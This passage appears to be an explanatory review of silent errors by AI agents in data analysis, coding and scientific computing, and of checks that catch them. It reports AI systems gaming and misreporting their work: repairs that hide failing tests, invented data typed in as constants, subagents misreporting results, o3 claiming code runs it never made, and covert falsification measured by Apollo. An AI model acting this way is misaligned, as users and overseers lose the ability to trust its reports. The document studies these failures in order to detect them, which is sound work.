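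An empty join can lead to a false finding. In a case from *DataSage* (2025), an agent was studying whether a summer marketing campaign had affected sales. One table stored dates as text and the other stored them as date objects, so no dates matched and the joined table was empty. The agent concluded that the campaign had no impact.

The software that checks for errors can fail in the same way. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes an agent system in everyday use whose audit counted only checks marked "fail". Checks that crashed were marked "error", so the audit left them out and reported no problems. In the same system, 67 checks ran an empty piece of code for months because their real code was stored under a different name. Empty code always succeeds, so all 67 passed. The operators found out only when they deliberately broke something to test a new check and the check still passed.

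Coding assistants sometimes make repairs that hide a warning, an error or a failing test without correcting the bug behind it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) includes a category for such repairs.

### Confident and wrong, five times over

An agent that misunderstood a request once could understand it the next time, so repeating the whole job might catch a misreading. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) tested this on 50 bug reports from five open-source Python projects, taken from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of such tasks. Four models each tried to fix every bug five times, starting each time from a fresh copy of the project. Mehta recorded how often an agent submitted a patch (a set of changes to the code) and how often the patched project passed its tests.

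| Model | Runs with a patch submitted | Runs that fixed the bug | Tasks with five patches, all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

GPT-5 always submitted a patch, and more than half of its patches failed. Gemini submitted far fewer but fixed more bugs. Mehta calls a task a "silent semantic failure" when a model submitted five patches for it and all five were wrong. These tasks account for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs and 80% of Llama 4's. Checking only whether the agents finished would have shown nothing unusual. All four models are now some way behind the best, so the percentages are probably different for today's best models.

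GPT-5 failed five times in a row on 19 of the 50 tasks. If its failures had been spread at random, with a 56% chance of failing on each run, it would have done so on about 3. Some bugs are harder than others, so this alone doesn't show that the model kept misreading them. Mehta also compared the wrong patches. On a scale from 0 to 1, the text of GPT-5's wrong patches overlapped by 0.27 when they were for the same task and by 0.01 when they were for different tasks. Mehta describes the patches for the same task as nearly identical, but 0.27 is too low for that, and any two attempts at the same bug are likely to change some of the same lines.

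A bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, is a more convincing example. Astropy was silently converting one type of table column into another, and the correct fix was to remove four lines that did the conversion. Claude instead interpreted the task as adding a warning about a future change while keeping the current behaviour. It spent 30 to 50 steps on this in each of its five runs. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about seven steps, and all ten patches failed. The misreading is a natural one because libraries often warn users before changing something. Running the same model again on the same bug report adds no information that would correct it.

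Different models can also fail the same task in the same way. Mehta's figures imply that Llama 4 failed this way on about 17 of the 19 tasks where GPT-5 did, but Llama 4 failed on so many tasks that chance alone would produce an overlap of 12 or 13. At least three of the four models failed this way on seven tasks, and every model failed eight of the tasks on every run. Mehta attributes these to bug reports whose obvious reading points away from the real fix. A faulty test that rejected correct fixes would produce the same result, and Mehta acknowledges that the tests are imperfect. On another 16 tasks, only one model failed this way, so asking a different model would sometimes help.

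Mehta tried two simple remedies. Asking the models to state their understanding of the bug before editing left Claude at 65% and moved GPT-5 from 44% to 46%. Asking GPT-5 to write and run a failing test first left it at 44%, although the number of tasks with five wrong patches fell from 19 to 16. If a model's interpretation of the bug is wrong, the test it writes is likely to contain the same error.

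In another experiment, with only ten tasks, Mehta fixed each bug before the agent started but still gave it the original report. The agent could have run the code, seen that the bug was gone and submitted nothing. Instead, every model changed the correct code on at least 60% of its runs.

### Why a narrow certificate is still worth having

Running the code still removes whole classes of error. In Roig's customer-age task, Granite 4 Small read the file and estimated the answer without running any code, and it failed all 30 trials. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote Python for the same task and succeeded in all 30. The models differ, so the code doesn't explain the whole gap. But on a related task, one of Granite's estimates was 305,460 when the correct total was 920,968.

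*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared answers in words with answers in code on 436 textbook problems about the atmosphere. Models that could write code well scored within roughly 3 percentage points either way. But some answers in words lost a minus sign or cut a long expression short, and code prevented this by evaluating the formula directly. In problems about the size of airborne particles, a correction depends on the diameter that the model is trying to find, so the calculation has to be repeated until the value settles. Answers in words often stopped after one round, or just stated that more rounds were needed, while programs could keep going until the value settled. The best models still had difficulty with judgement, especially noticing when the conditions of a problem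 ruled out a familiar method.

Asking for code also makes invented results easier to find. Llama 4 Maverick once failed to get its program working in Roig's customer-age task, so it made up a count of 100 customers and an average age of 35.5 and saved those as its answer. Running the code that saved them would reproduce both numbers, but anyone who read that code would see them typed in as constants, with no line that read the customer file.

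The run also narrows down where an error can be. In the shop example, a checker who has re-run the program and got 320 knows that any mistake isn't in the adding or dividing. She still has to check the customer table, the sign of the refund and what the manager meant by "average", but she can correct the code for any of these and see how the answer changes.

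## What mistakes do AI agents make in data analysis and scientific computing?

Yan and colleagues divide the silent errors that agents make in data analysis into five types: wrong scope, wrong transformation, wrong calculation, wrong output and invented data. The types roughly follow the order in which an agent works.

### Five types of silent error

Agents can get the scope of an analysis wrong by choosing the wrong files, columns or rows. Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, tested agents on 104 questions about data spread over several databases. One agent needed to find a book's language and searched the description column, but the language was in the `details` column.

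A transformation prepares data for calculation, for example by cleaning text or joining tables. In a case from Yan and colleagues, an agent used an inner join, which keeps only rows with a match in both tables. The join ran normally but dropped one year of data from the result.

A wrong calculation applies the wrong formula or statistical definition to the right data. Ma and colleagues describe an agent asked to average the reviews of books from each decade. It averaged each book's reviews and then averaged those averages. If one book has 99 reviews averaging 3 stars and another has a single 5-star review, the agent's method gives 4, but the average of all 100 reviews is 3.02. Some definitions also require knowledge that isn't in the data. To measure how much a share price fluctuates, an analyst has to use prices adjusted for share splits, because a split can halve the price overnight without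 costing the owners anything.

An agent can also do the analysis correctly but report the results in the wrong format. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 20 large biological analyses. Claude Opus 5 did well on most of them but formatted some results incorrectly on three, which lowered its average score to 0.41, compared with 0.48 for the best model.

Finally, an agent may invent data when the real data are missing or hard to process, as IBM's Granite 4 Small did when it filled its own database tables with made-up rows. Koch and colleagues found that made-up or placeholder results were especially common in the lowest-scoring attempts. *DSAEval* treats invented results as a particular concern because data analysis often ends in a written report, whose readers may never look at the code.

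These types of mistake can overlap. In one of Ma and colleagues' medical datasets, an agent identified men by searching for the letters MALE, which also occur in FEMALE, so it labelled women as men. One auditor might classify this as selecting the wrong patients and another as transforming text incorrectly.

### Checking operations as the agent works

Yan and colleagues audited DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own plans and results. They ran it on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks: 104 from KramaBench, which uses large collections of mixed files from fields such as archaeology and law; 500 from DA-Code, which covers cleaning, exploring and modelling data; and 450 from DABStep, which uses financial data. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 tasks, and 405 of these failures (69.8%) were the silent errors mentioned earlier. Only 84 runs delivered nothing.

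RADAR is a system that checks an agent's operations while the agent works. The agent chooses from eight types of operation, such as loading a table, listing a column's values, querying a database or running Python, and must declare the inputs and settings each time. RADAR records these along with what the operation returned, such as the column names and the number of rows. Before it runs a query, it compares the query with its records. If the two conflict, RADAR rejects the query and shows the agent the evidence, and the agent decides how to revise the query.

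Suppose an agent wants to count a company's sales in the United States:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM sales
WHERE country = 'United States'
```

If a query looks for `United States` but the table uses `USA`, the query runs and returns zero. RADAR can reject the query if it has already listed the column's values and found only `USA` and `Canada`, but only when that list is complete, meaning the list has as many distinct values as the column. RADAR also limits how many values it will list. If the agent has seen only a sample of the rows, `United States` might appear in the rest, so RADAR lets the query run.

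RADAR also rejects a query that combines two tables that each have several rows without a rule for pairing them, unless the agent specifies that the query should return every combination. This prevents the 25-row table of rankings described earlier. When a query runs but returns no rows, RADAR shows the agent the values involved and lets it decide what to do, because an empty result can be correct.

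| Silent errors, as % of delivered answers | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| Wrong transformation | 12.4 | 3.7 |
| Wrong calculation, wrong output or invented data (by subtraction) | 11.8 | 8.8 |
| All types | 41.8 | 28.1 |

RADAR made 289 silent errors on the same 1,054 tasks, compared with DS-STAR's 405. Most of the improvement came from transformation errors, which fell from about 120 to 38, judging by the error rates. Scope errors fell only from about 171 to 161 and make up more than half of RADAR's total.

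Scope errors are harder to catch because RADAR checks for conflicts between an operation and the data, and a wrong scope often creates none. If a manager asks about "American sales", a query for `USA` and a query for both countries will pass every check. The right choice depends on what she meant, which the column doesn't show. A join without a pairing rule, however, is usually a mistake whatever the question was.

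Finding the right files is only part of the difficulty. When Yan and colleagues supplied the correct files for KramaBench, DS-STAR's score rose from 0.484 to 0.580 and RADAR's from 0.723 to 0.747. Both agents still lost at least a quarter of the marks, so most of their failures must have had other causes, such as choosing the wrong rows or method.

RADAR's lower error count comes partly from its checks and partly from a search of the files before the analysis starts. The search gives the agent relevant extracts, noting where each came from and how much of the source it covers. Silent errors rose from 289 to 409 without the search, and to 377 with the search but without the checks.

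All these error counts come from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Yan and colleagues tried two other models on KramaBench, where RADAR again scored highest, but they compared only scores. A stronger model might make fewer transformation errors, leaving RADAR less to fix.

### How much depends on the definition of scope

Ma and colleagues found far fewer errors in the choice of data. They had GPT-5 classify wrong answers from three agents. Of these, 57% had a faulty implementation, 31% had a plan that couldn't have produced the right answer, and 11% used the wrong data. The best of the three agents, GPT-5.5, answered 57% of the questions correctly.

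The two studies probably disagree less than these numbers suggest. Ma and colleagues define wrong data as the wrong table or column, so they count a filter that picks the wrong rows as a fault in the plan or its implementation. Their agents also received descriptions of the databases and hints about flaws in the data. The percentages are also rough. When GPT-5.4 classified the same runs, it attributed 44% to implementation, 42% to planning and 13% to data selection. A human reviewer agreed fully with GPT-5's classification on 20 of 30 runs.

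An agent can miss a problem that it isn't looking for. Ma and colleagues corrupted the contract numbers in a dataset of US government contracts, for example by swapping zeros with the letter O, so that many rows no longer matched. With a hint about this, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 53.5 tool calls per attempt and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 48.9. Without the hint, they averaged 39.4 and 22.7, never discovered the corruption and returned wrong answers. On a different dataset, a hint led an agent to abandon a correct answer because it hadn't cleaned up a kind of corruption that didn't affect that question.

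### Analyses at the scale of a study

The original BixBench, published in 2025, asked short questions about biological data. According to *Speak to a Protein* (2025), leading models answered about 17% of them correctly when they had to write their own answers. In the successor by Koch and colleagues, an agent gets the raw data from a published study, 67 gigabytes on average, and has up to 24 hours to reproduce the study's results. The results are files, such as a table of genes more active in one group of cells than in another.

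The instructions specify the tools, settings and filters to use, so the agent doesn't have to choose a method. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, reproduced only 48% of the results closely enough to pass. Models scored an average of 0.10 on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of data, and 0.36 on tasks with less.

This pass mark may be too strict. A program grades each file by multiplying several scores, such as those for including the right genes, including the right samples and getting the values right. Three scores of 0.92 multiply to 0.78, below the pass mark of 0.80. Koch and colleagues chose 0.80 because it was the average score of files that biologists judged to have kept the original meaning. Some of those acceptable files must therefore have scored below 0.80, and the benchmark would fail them.

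Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors accumulate over a long analysis, but this doesn't fully explain the pass rates. Results one step from the raw data passed 30% of the time, results two steps away passed 44% of the time, and results three or more steps away passed 24% of the time. The drop after two steps fits the explanation, but if accumulation were the only cause, results one step away would have passed most often.

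### What stronger models have stopped getting wrong

Weak agents often fail before they produce a result. *DSAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on data science tasks on an ordinary computer desktop, attributes 97–98% of open-source agents' failures to misjudging what is on the screen. GPT-4o also failed mostly for this reason. Stronger models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also failed because of errors in commands, code and reasoning.

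*OSWorld-Science* (2026) finds a similar change in more recent models. On tasks where an agent had to set up a physical simulation and run the program that solves its equations (the solver), weaker models often never launched the solver or couldn't get it past a start-up error. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed eight times, always after the solver was running.

Across all the models, 25 failed runs delivered both of the required result files. In eight of these, the agent could see signs of the problem before it declared the task finished. Some runs had final residuals of around 0.0001. A residual measures how far the numbers are from satisfying the equations, so a large one can mean that the solver stopped too early. Others included rows from time zero, before the simulation had computed anything. Agents that chose to stop usually had plenty of steps left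 for checking, with a median of 66 unused.

On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 tasks in fields such as biology and geoscience, an agent's programs also failed more often by giving wrong results than by not running. *SciNav* (2026), which presents the agent, examined a sample of about 20 failures. In 68.4% of them, the program ran but gave wrong results, and in 15.8% it didn't run. In the rest, the agent had produced a correct solution but chose a different one.

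*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) tested agents on simulated laboratory instruments and found that they were better at taking measurements than at analyzing them. Every agent met 70–83% of the criteria for taking measurements, which included finding the instrument, setting it up and running the code. For analysis, which included choosing a formula and extracting a physical quantity, the agents met between 28% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 46% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the criteria.

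Maintaining scientific software also requires scientific knowledge. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) traces failed repairs to causes including gaps in that knowledge, fixes that address only the visible symptom, and fixes that leave other affected parts of the software unchanged. An agent that doesn't know the science may not recognise that a plausible result is wrong. Simulations raise further problems, such as unstable numerical methods and badly chosen boundary conditions.

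Most of these comparisons cover only a few models, and they measure different kinds of work, but they consistently show that stronger agents are better at getting a program to run. This makes a successful run less informative. Crashes expose many of the weak agents' failures, while a stronger agent's failures are more likely to come with a complete set of results.

### Two research projects and two rejections

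*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions without an answer key. These were the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. For each project, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors to produce a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

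The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They supplied code for every result and a single script to reproduce them all. People intervened only to fix a bug in the software running the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

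The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The main faults were the agents' choice of experiments and the conclusions they drew. The agents tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped the ideas when these weak tests failed. In the project on detecting changed data, the agent tried several signals from inside the model. None worked, so it argued that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". Re-running the script would reproduce the failed tests exactly, but it couldn't show that a better test would also fail.

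AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as human reviewers, and the agents' own reviewer didn't recommend acceptance in any of about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5 hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

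The agents were better at catching narrower mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent, a helper that the main agent had started, invented or misreported results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check its helpers, caught all five. In the detection project, a second experiment seemed to overturn the main finding until the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

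Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the research team are publicly sceptical that runaway AI self-improvement is close, which they disclose as a possible bias. The team repeated the detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and most of the same problems appeared, although this agent did find and use a real dataset in which the data had changed. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. The result fits *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents tried to rediscover published findings and most of their errors came from planning the research and drawing conclusions.

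### When the answer key is wrong

Most of the scores above depend on an answer key, which can itself contain mistakes. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to compare the question, reference program and marking script for each task in ScienceAgentBench. It found 12 defects, all of which the benchmark's creators confirmed, even though nine outside experts had helped check the tasks. In one task, the instructions named a different file of recordings from the one the reference program used. Another task required the agent to list drugs in a notation for chemical structures, but the marking script checked for their ordinary names.

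When experts reviewed 50 BixBench tasks again, they changed the question, the answer or both in 17 of them. *Speak to a Protein* reports a top score of 88.7% on the corrected set, by an agent specialised in this kind of biology. That is far above the original 17%, but the tasks and the agents are different, so we can't tell how much of the increase is due to the corrections.

*Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) presents another agent, whose developers reviewed all 205 BixBench tasks. They traced disagreements between its answers and the key to five sources: ordinary agent errors, vague questions, reference programs that didn't match the written question, changes in software or databases, and faulty data files. Developers have an interest in blaming the key for their agent's mistakes, but the experts' corrections to 17 of 50 tasks make the finding plausible.

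Ma and colleagues cite even higher error rates for two sets of database questions, 52.8% for BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% for Spider 2.0-Snow. A faulty answer key can make agents look better or worse than they are. Tu and colleagues report that correcting ScienceAgentBench raised some scores and lowered others.

Many faults in answer keys are choices of scope or method that nobody wrote into the question. One BixBench question asked for all the genes whose activity differed significantly between two groups, but didn't mention that the reference program left out two samples, KL3 and WL3. An agent that used every sample would get a different answer, and an auditor would probably record a scope error. Some of the scope errors that RADAR failed to prevent may be of this kind, although Tu and colleagues didn't examine the benchmarks that Yan and colleagues used. Human experts scored only 0.768 on KramaBench,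 which could mean that the tasks are hard, that the questions are unclear or that some of the reference answers are wrong.

Tu and colleagues tested five models as auditors on the 50 BixBench tasks, for less than 15 dollars in total. Together, the models found 20 of the 24 faults that the experts had corrected. All five also flagged the two missing samples, which the experts had overlooked. But they reported 383 possible problems in total, many of them duplicates or minor points, so someone who knows the biology still has to decide which ones matter.

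## Does the stated answer follow from the program that ran?

When an agent hands over a program, the program's output and an answer, the answer may not have come from the output, though readers will usually assume it did. In tool-integrated reasoning, the model reads the output and then writes the answer itself, so the two can differ. A checker therefore has to ask whether the answer matches the output, whether it depends on the output, and whether the agent's description of the program matches the code.

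Suppose the shop's customer B, who spent 200, was really a member of staff testing the website, and the manager wants revenue without test orders. The agent's program forgets to leave B out, adds 100, 200 and 300, and prints 600. The agent could then go wrong in several ways:

| What the agent does | Answer matches output | Answer depends on output | Description matches code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles on 600 before the run, would keep it whatever the program printed, and claims to have left out the test order | Yes | No | No |
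| Takes the output to be in thousands, reports 600,000, and claims to have left out the test order | No | Yes | No |
| Correctly describes the code as adding every order, but reports 500 after a slip in its own mental arithmetic | No | No | Yes |

An agent could also copy the 600 from the output and correctly explain that it had added every order. The manager still wouldn't have the 400 she asked for, but she could see why.

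Software can compare an answer with a program's output, and a person can compare a description with the code. Checking whether the answer depends on the output is harder, because it requires knowing what the agent would have answered if the output had been different. Researchers call the degree of dependence faithfulness, and they usually measure it by changing the work and asking for the answer again.

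### When a model overrules the interpreter

*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of an answer that contradicts the program's output. The problem asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The model's program returned 17, but the model answered 18, which it had reached by reasoning in words. The program was right. The curve passes through (4, −1), where the squared distance is 16 + 1 = 17, so 18 can't be the smallest.

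Xu and colleagues had a language model audit more than 32,000 solutions by open models trained to use an interpreter. The auditor was given the correct answer to each problem and judged whether the solver's reasoning conflicted with its code's output. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained such a conflict, and in more than half of the conflicts the solver kept its own result instead of the code's.

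A model can be right to keep its own result when the program's output differs, since the program may be wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore counted the wrong answers in which the code had returned a correct result and the model had ignored it. These cases made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four problem sets.

The exact figures depend on how well the auditing model read the solutions. The prompts may also have encouraged some of the behaviour. The instructions for one family of models, SimpleTIR, described the result of running code as "only auxiliary" and told the model it could choose whether to believe that result.

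The remedy in *When to Trust Tools?* uses the model's confidence in its own code. A language model writes code one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Xu and colleagues take the highest probability at each position and calculate the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n values. Four tokens with values of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.80 give a confidence of about 0.94, so one low-probability token can bring a block this short below the threshold of 0.96.

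If the confidence reaches the threshold, the software adds a sentence to the model's reasoning, saying that it trusts the code and should believe the result. Below the threshold, the inserted sentence expresses no confidence and suggests improving the code or reconsidering the approach. Across eight models, this raised average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. A gain of this size is plausible, because if a model gets 45% of problems wrong, 15% of those errors are almost 7% of all the problems.

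With a very low threshold, the models accepted nearly every output and their accuracy fell, so always accepting the interpreter's output is not the best policy either. All eight models were open and fairly small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the strongest current models may handle these conflicts better. A model can also write the wrong program with high confidence, and the inserted sentence would then push it towards the wrong answer.

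### Changing the work to see if the answer changes

Even when an answer agrees with the work shown for it, the model may have reached it by another route. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested for this by editing a model's work before it gave its final answer. They used tasks in which the work completely determines the answer. In one, the model grades a chemistry student by marking items on a checklist true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. In another, it works through a short function like this one, recording the value of each variable:

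```
def f(x):
    y = x + 1
    return y * 2
```

For `f(3)`, the correct record has y = 4 and the answer is 8. Researchers might change the record to y = 7 and ask the model to continue from there. The model should now answer 14 if it relies on the record, but it will answer 8 again if it goes back to the function.

There are two measures. Let m be the model's original work and y its answer, let m* be the edited work and y* the answer after the edit, and let C be the rule that turns the work into an answer. For N cases, the scores are:

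```
F_ID     = (cases where C(m) = y) / N
F_Strong = (cases where C(m) = y and C(m*) = y*) / N
```

F_ID is the share of answers that agree with the original work. F_Strong also requires the answer to change correctly when the work is edited. If 80 of 100 answers agree with the original checklists, and 60 of those 80 also change correctly after the edit, the scores are 0.80 and 0.60. The 20-point gap comes from answers that looked faithful but did not change correctly after the edit.

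Somov and colleagues tested 12 open models and report average gaps of around 18 to 23 points on the chemistry grading, the functions and a set of claims to fact-check. The average gap was about 7 points on their fourth dataset, which involves checking statements against tables. The largest gap for a single model was on the functions, where the score of the largest model, Qwen3-235B, fell from 0.74 to 0.16. That model could probably read code well enough to work out the answers without the record.

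Good judgement about which edits to accept doesn't explain these results. A model that ignores a false value planted in a correct record does give the right answer, which most users would prefer. But when the researchers replaced faulty work with correct work, the models generally followed the corrections less often than they followed planted errors. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers corrected only cases that the model had got wrong, and those may be harder.

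Telling the models that someone might have edited the work, and that they should give the work priority, had mixed effects. The strongest version of this instruction raised Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong from 0.52 to 0.63 on chemistry grading but lowered it from 0.31 to 0.21 on fact-checking. Training the model on examples of following the edits raised F_Strong on grading more, to 0.73. On fact-checking, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 63% to 92% and made the model's answers agree better with its checklists (F_ID rose from 0.72 to 0.93), but the answers didn't depend on the checklists any more than before (F_Strong stayed at about 0.3).

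### What a tool fixes, and what it can't

The gap fell below 3 points in most combinations of model and dataset when a small program computed the final grade. The model still filled in the checklist, but it then passed its true and false marks to the program, whose result counted as the answer. Very small models were the main exceptions, as they had trouble passing on the marks correctly. Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 26 points on chemistry grading.

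Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap came from difficulty computing the last step. On the functions, however, they think the stronger models had been bypassing the record and that the tool blocked this shortcut. The tool also makes a good score easier to get, because the model no longer states its own answer and only has to copy its work into the tool. Faithful Chain-of-Thought gets its faithfulness in the same way, by having a solver produce the answer.

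None of this shows that the tool's input was correct. In one of the chemistry examples, Qwen-3 8B marked four of the eight checklist items true and then gave a grade of 6. (Somov and colleagues describe the checklist as supporting a 6, but only four items are marked true.) The correct checklist had two true items. A tool counting the model's marks would have returned 4, which follows from the model's checklist but is twice the correct grade.

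### Tool calls that do no work

An agent may also run code that contributes little or nothing to its answer. Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *CodeV*, using models that answer questions about large, detailed photographs. The answer often depends on a small object, so the models can write code to crop the image and look more closely. For each correct answer from two such models, Hou and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether any of the crops showed an object the question was about. There was a relevant crop for 57% of the correct answers from DeepEyes and 43% of those from Pixel-Reasoner.

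A third model, Thyme, called a tool in fewer than 10% of its attempts, although it often wrote as if it had a cropped image. Someone who read only its explanation would think it had examined the evidence.

A model can produce a relevant crop without using it, so Hou and colleagues also masked the crops, replaced them with noise or a different part of the picture, or removed them. The final answers of DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner changed in only 1% to 6% of cases. Both models still had the original photograph and may have found the object there. Either way, the crops were poor evidence of how the models had reached their answers.

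Hou and colleagues blame how developers train these models. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can earn it even if its crop is useless, and a bonus for calling a tool rewards the useless crop directly. They trained a model, CodeV, with an additional reward for crops that help answer the question. The judge that awards it receives the question and the crop but not the model's reasoning, so persuasive writing can't influence it. On the main set of photographs, CodeV and DeepEyes both answered 84.8% of the questions correctly, but CodeV gave a correct answer with a relevant crop 68% of the time, compared with 50% for DeepEyes.

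Tampering with the crops changed CodeV's final answer in only 8% to 10% of cases, but it changed the model's written reasoning in at least 79%. CodeV often detected that something was wrong, tried another crop or approach, and reached the same answer. A test that measures only the final answer can therefore underestimate how much a model responds to a tool's output.

### When the description doesn't match the code

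The people who receive an analysis often read the explanation and skip the code. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* imagines an analyst who asks which region had the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter, excluding trial accounts. The agent explains that it excluded the trial accounts, but the query includes them. A simplified version of such a query might be:

```
SELECT region,
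       SUM(amount) / COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) AS average
FROM sales
GROUP BY region
ORDER BY average DESC
```

The query doesn't refer to account type anywhere, so the filter described in the explanation doesn't exist. The query may still return the right region. If trial customers bought nothing last quarter and don't appear in the sales table, the missing filter makes no difference, but the same query could return the wrong region next quarter.

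The paper also reports a small experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions. When the model wrote only a query, 84 queries ran, and the answer was consistent with the record in all 84 cases. When it first summarised its plan in words, 83 queries ran, but only 67 cases passed the consistency check, which now also covered the summary. A summary is easier for readers to follow than a query, but it can introduce additional errors.

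In the experiment, between 46% and 59% of the correct answers came from queries that failed the paper's checks, depending on the prompt. These percentages are very uncertain because each prompt produced only 20 to 24 correct answers. The 95% confidence interval for the middle figure, 55%, is 32% to 77%. The true share of correct answers that came from faulty queries is probably lower, because the checking software also rejected some queries that were written differently from the reference but may have been equivalent to it.

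To make descriptions checkable, the paper proposes that an agent fill in a structured record before it writes the query. The record lists the tables, filters, grouping and formula, so software can compare each item with the query. If the record contains a filter for trial accounts and the query doesn't, the software can block the answer or send it to a person. In the experiment, all 82 queries that ran after such a record passed the consistency check. But if the agent misunderstands the question and leaves the filter out of both the record and the query, the comparison won't detect the mistake.

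### Claims of runs that never happened

Sometimes a model states an answer without having run a program. In 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code for users, although it had no tool for running code in those tests. OpenAI says the released version can use Python while it reasons. But a model with access to a tool may still not use it, as Thyme and some of the agents in Gurram's experiments showed.

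In a related case, Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini for the result of a piece of code and insisted that it carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They present its response as an example of a model claiming to have done a task it couldn't do. They note that when a model doesn't write out its reasoning, it can be unclear whether such a claim comes from hallucination, a wish to please or deliberate deception. They argue that the written reasoning of models like o3-mini often shows that the deception is intentional. A checker doesn't need to determine which explanation is right, since under all of them the answer didn't come from running the code.

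A model can also run a tool and then misreport the result. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* includes a test of whether a model falsifies measurements that it takes with one tool and reports to an auditor with another. Across 24 test environments, o3 took covert actions 5.1% of the time and GPT-5 2.5% of the time. A version of GPT-5 trained only to be helpful did so 28% of the time. These rates are averages over many kinds of test, so they don't measure how often the models falsified measurements.

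Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to invent inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task. But it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. If an operator instructs it to assert something it knows to be false, it complies more often when it judges the harm to be low. Most of these results come from Anthropic's own tests.

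Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. This makes the reasoning weaker evidence about whether a run took place and makes signed tool receipts more useful.

### Letting the program print the answer

The simplest way to make an answer follow from a program is to have the program print it. For the shop, the agent could write:

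```
orders = [("A", 100, "real"), ("B", 200, "test"), ("C", 300, "real")]
kept = [amount for name, amount, kind in orders if kind != "test"]

print(f"Revenue was {sum(kept)}, from {len(kept)} of {len(orders)} orders.")
```

This prints "Revenue was 400, from 2 of 3 orders." If the software passes this sentence straight to the manager, the agent cannot mistype the number or replace it with one of its own. PAL worked in much the same way. The program should also do any final conversion, such as converting hours to a clock time in Chen and colleagues' train problem.

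The order count in the sentence also helps the manager check the description. If the agent forgot the filter, the program would print "Revenue was 600, from 3 of 3 orders", and the manager could see that nothing had been left out. A phrase such as "excluding test orders" would be less useful, because the program would print it even without the filter.

Longer reports can use the same method. The program saves its results to a file, and the agent writes the text with a named placeholder, such as `{revenue}`, wherever a number belongs. Ordinary software then fills in the placeholders from the file and rejects any draft in which the agent has typed a result itself. If the data change, rerunning the program updates every number in the report. The agent still writes the words around the numbers, so it could describe a rise of 1% as dramatic, and a person has to check for that.

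A program can also print a number that someone typed into it, like Llama 4 Maverick's made-up customer count. A checker can catch this with the kind of test Somov and colleagues used. If she changes C's order from 300 to 400, the revenue should rise from 400 to 500. If the revenue doesn't change, the program isn't calculating it from the orders.

An agent should still question an implausible output, such as an average customer age of zero. If it doubts a result, it should correct the program and run it again. If it writes a different number in the report instead, nobody else can reproduce that number.

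## What do assertions, contracts and property-based tests add?

A program can run without an error and still print the wrong answer, as the shop's program did with a duplicate customer, a misread refund and the wrong kind of average. To catch such mistakes, someone has to state what should be true of the program and have a machine check it. The checks below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

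| Check | What a pass certifies | Who supplies the specification |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | It didn't crash on this input | Nobody |
| Examples pass | The output is right for the listed inputs | Whoever worked out the expected outputs |
| Assertions hold | The stated conditions were true during this run | Whoever wrote the conditions |
| Contracts hold | Each function received what it requires and returned what it promises, on every call so far | Whoever designed the functions |
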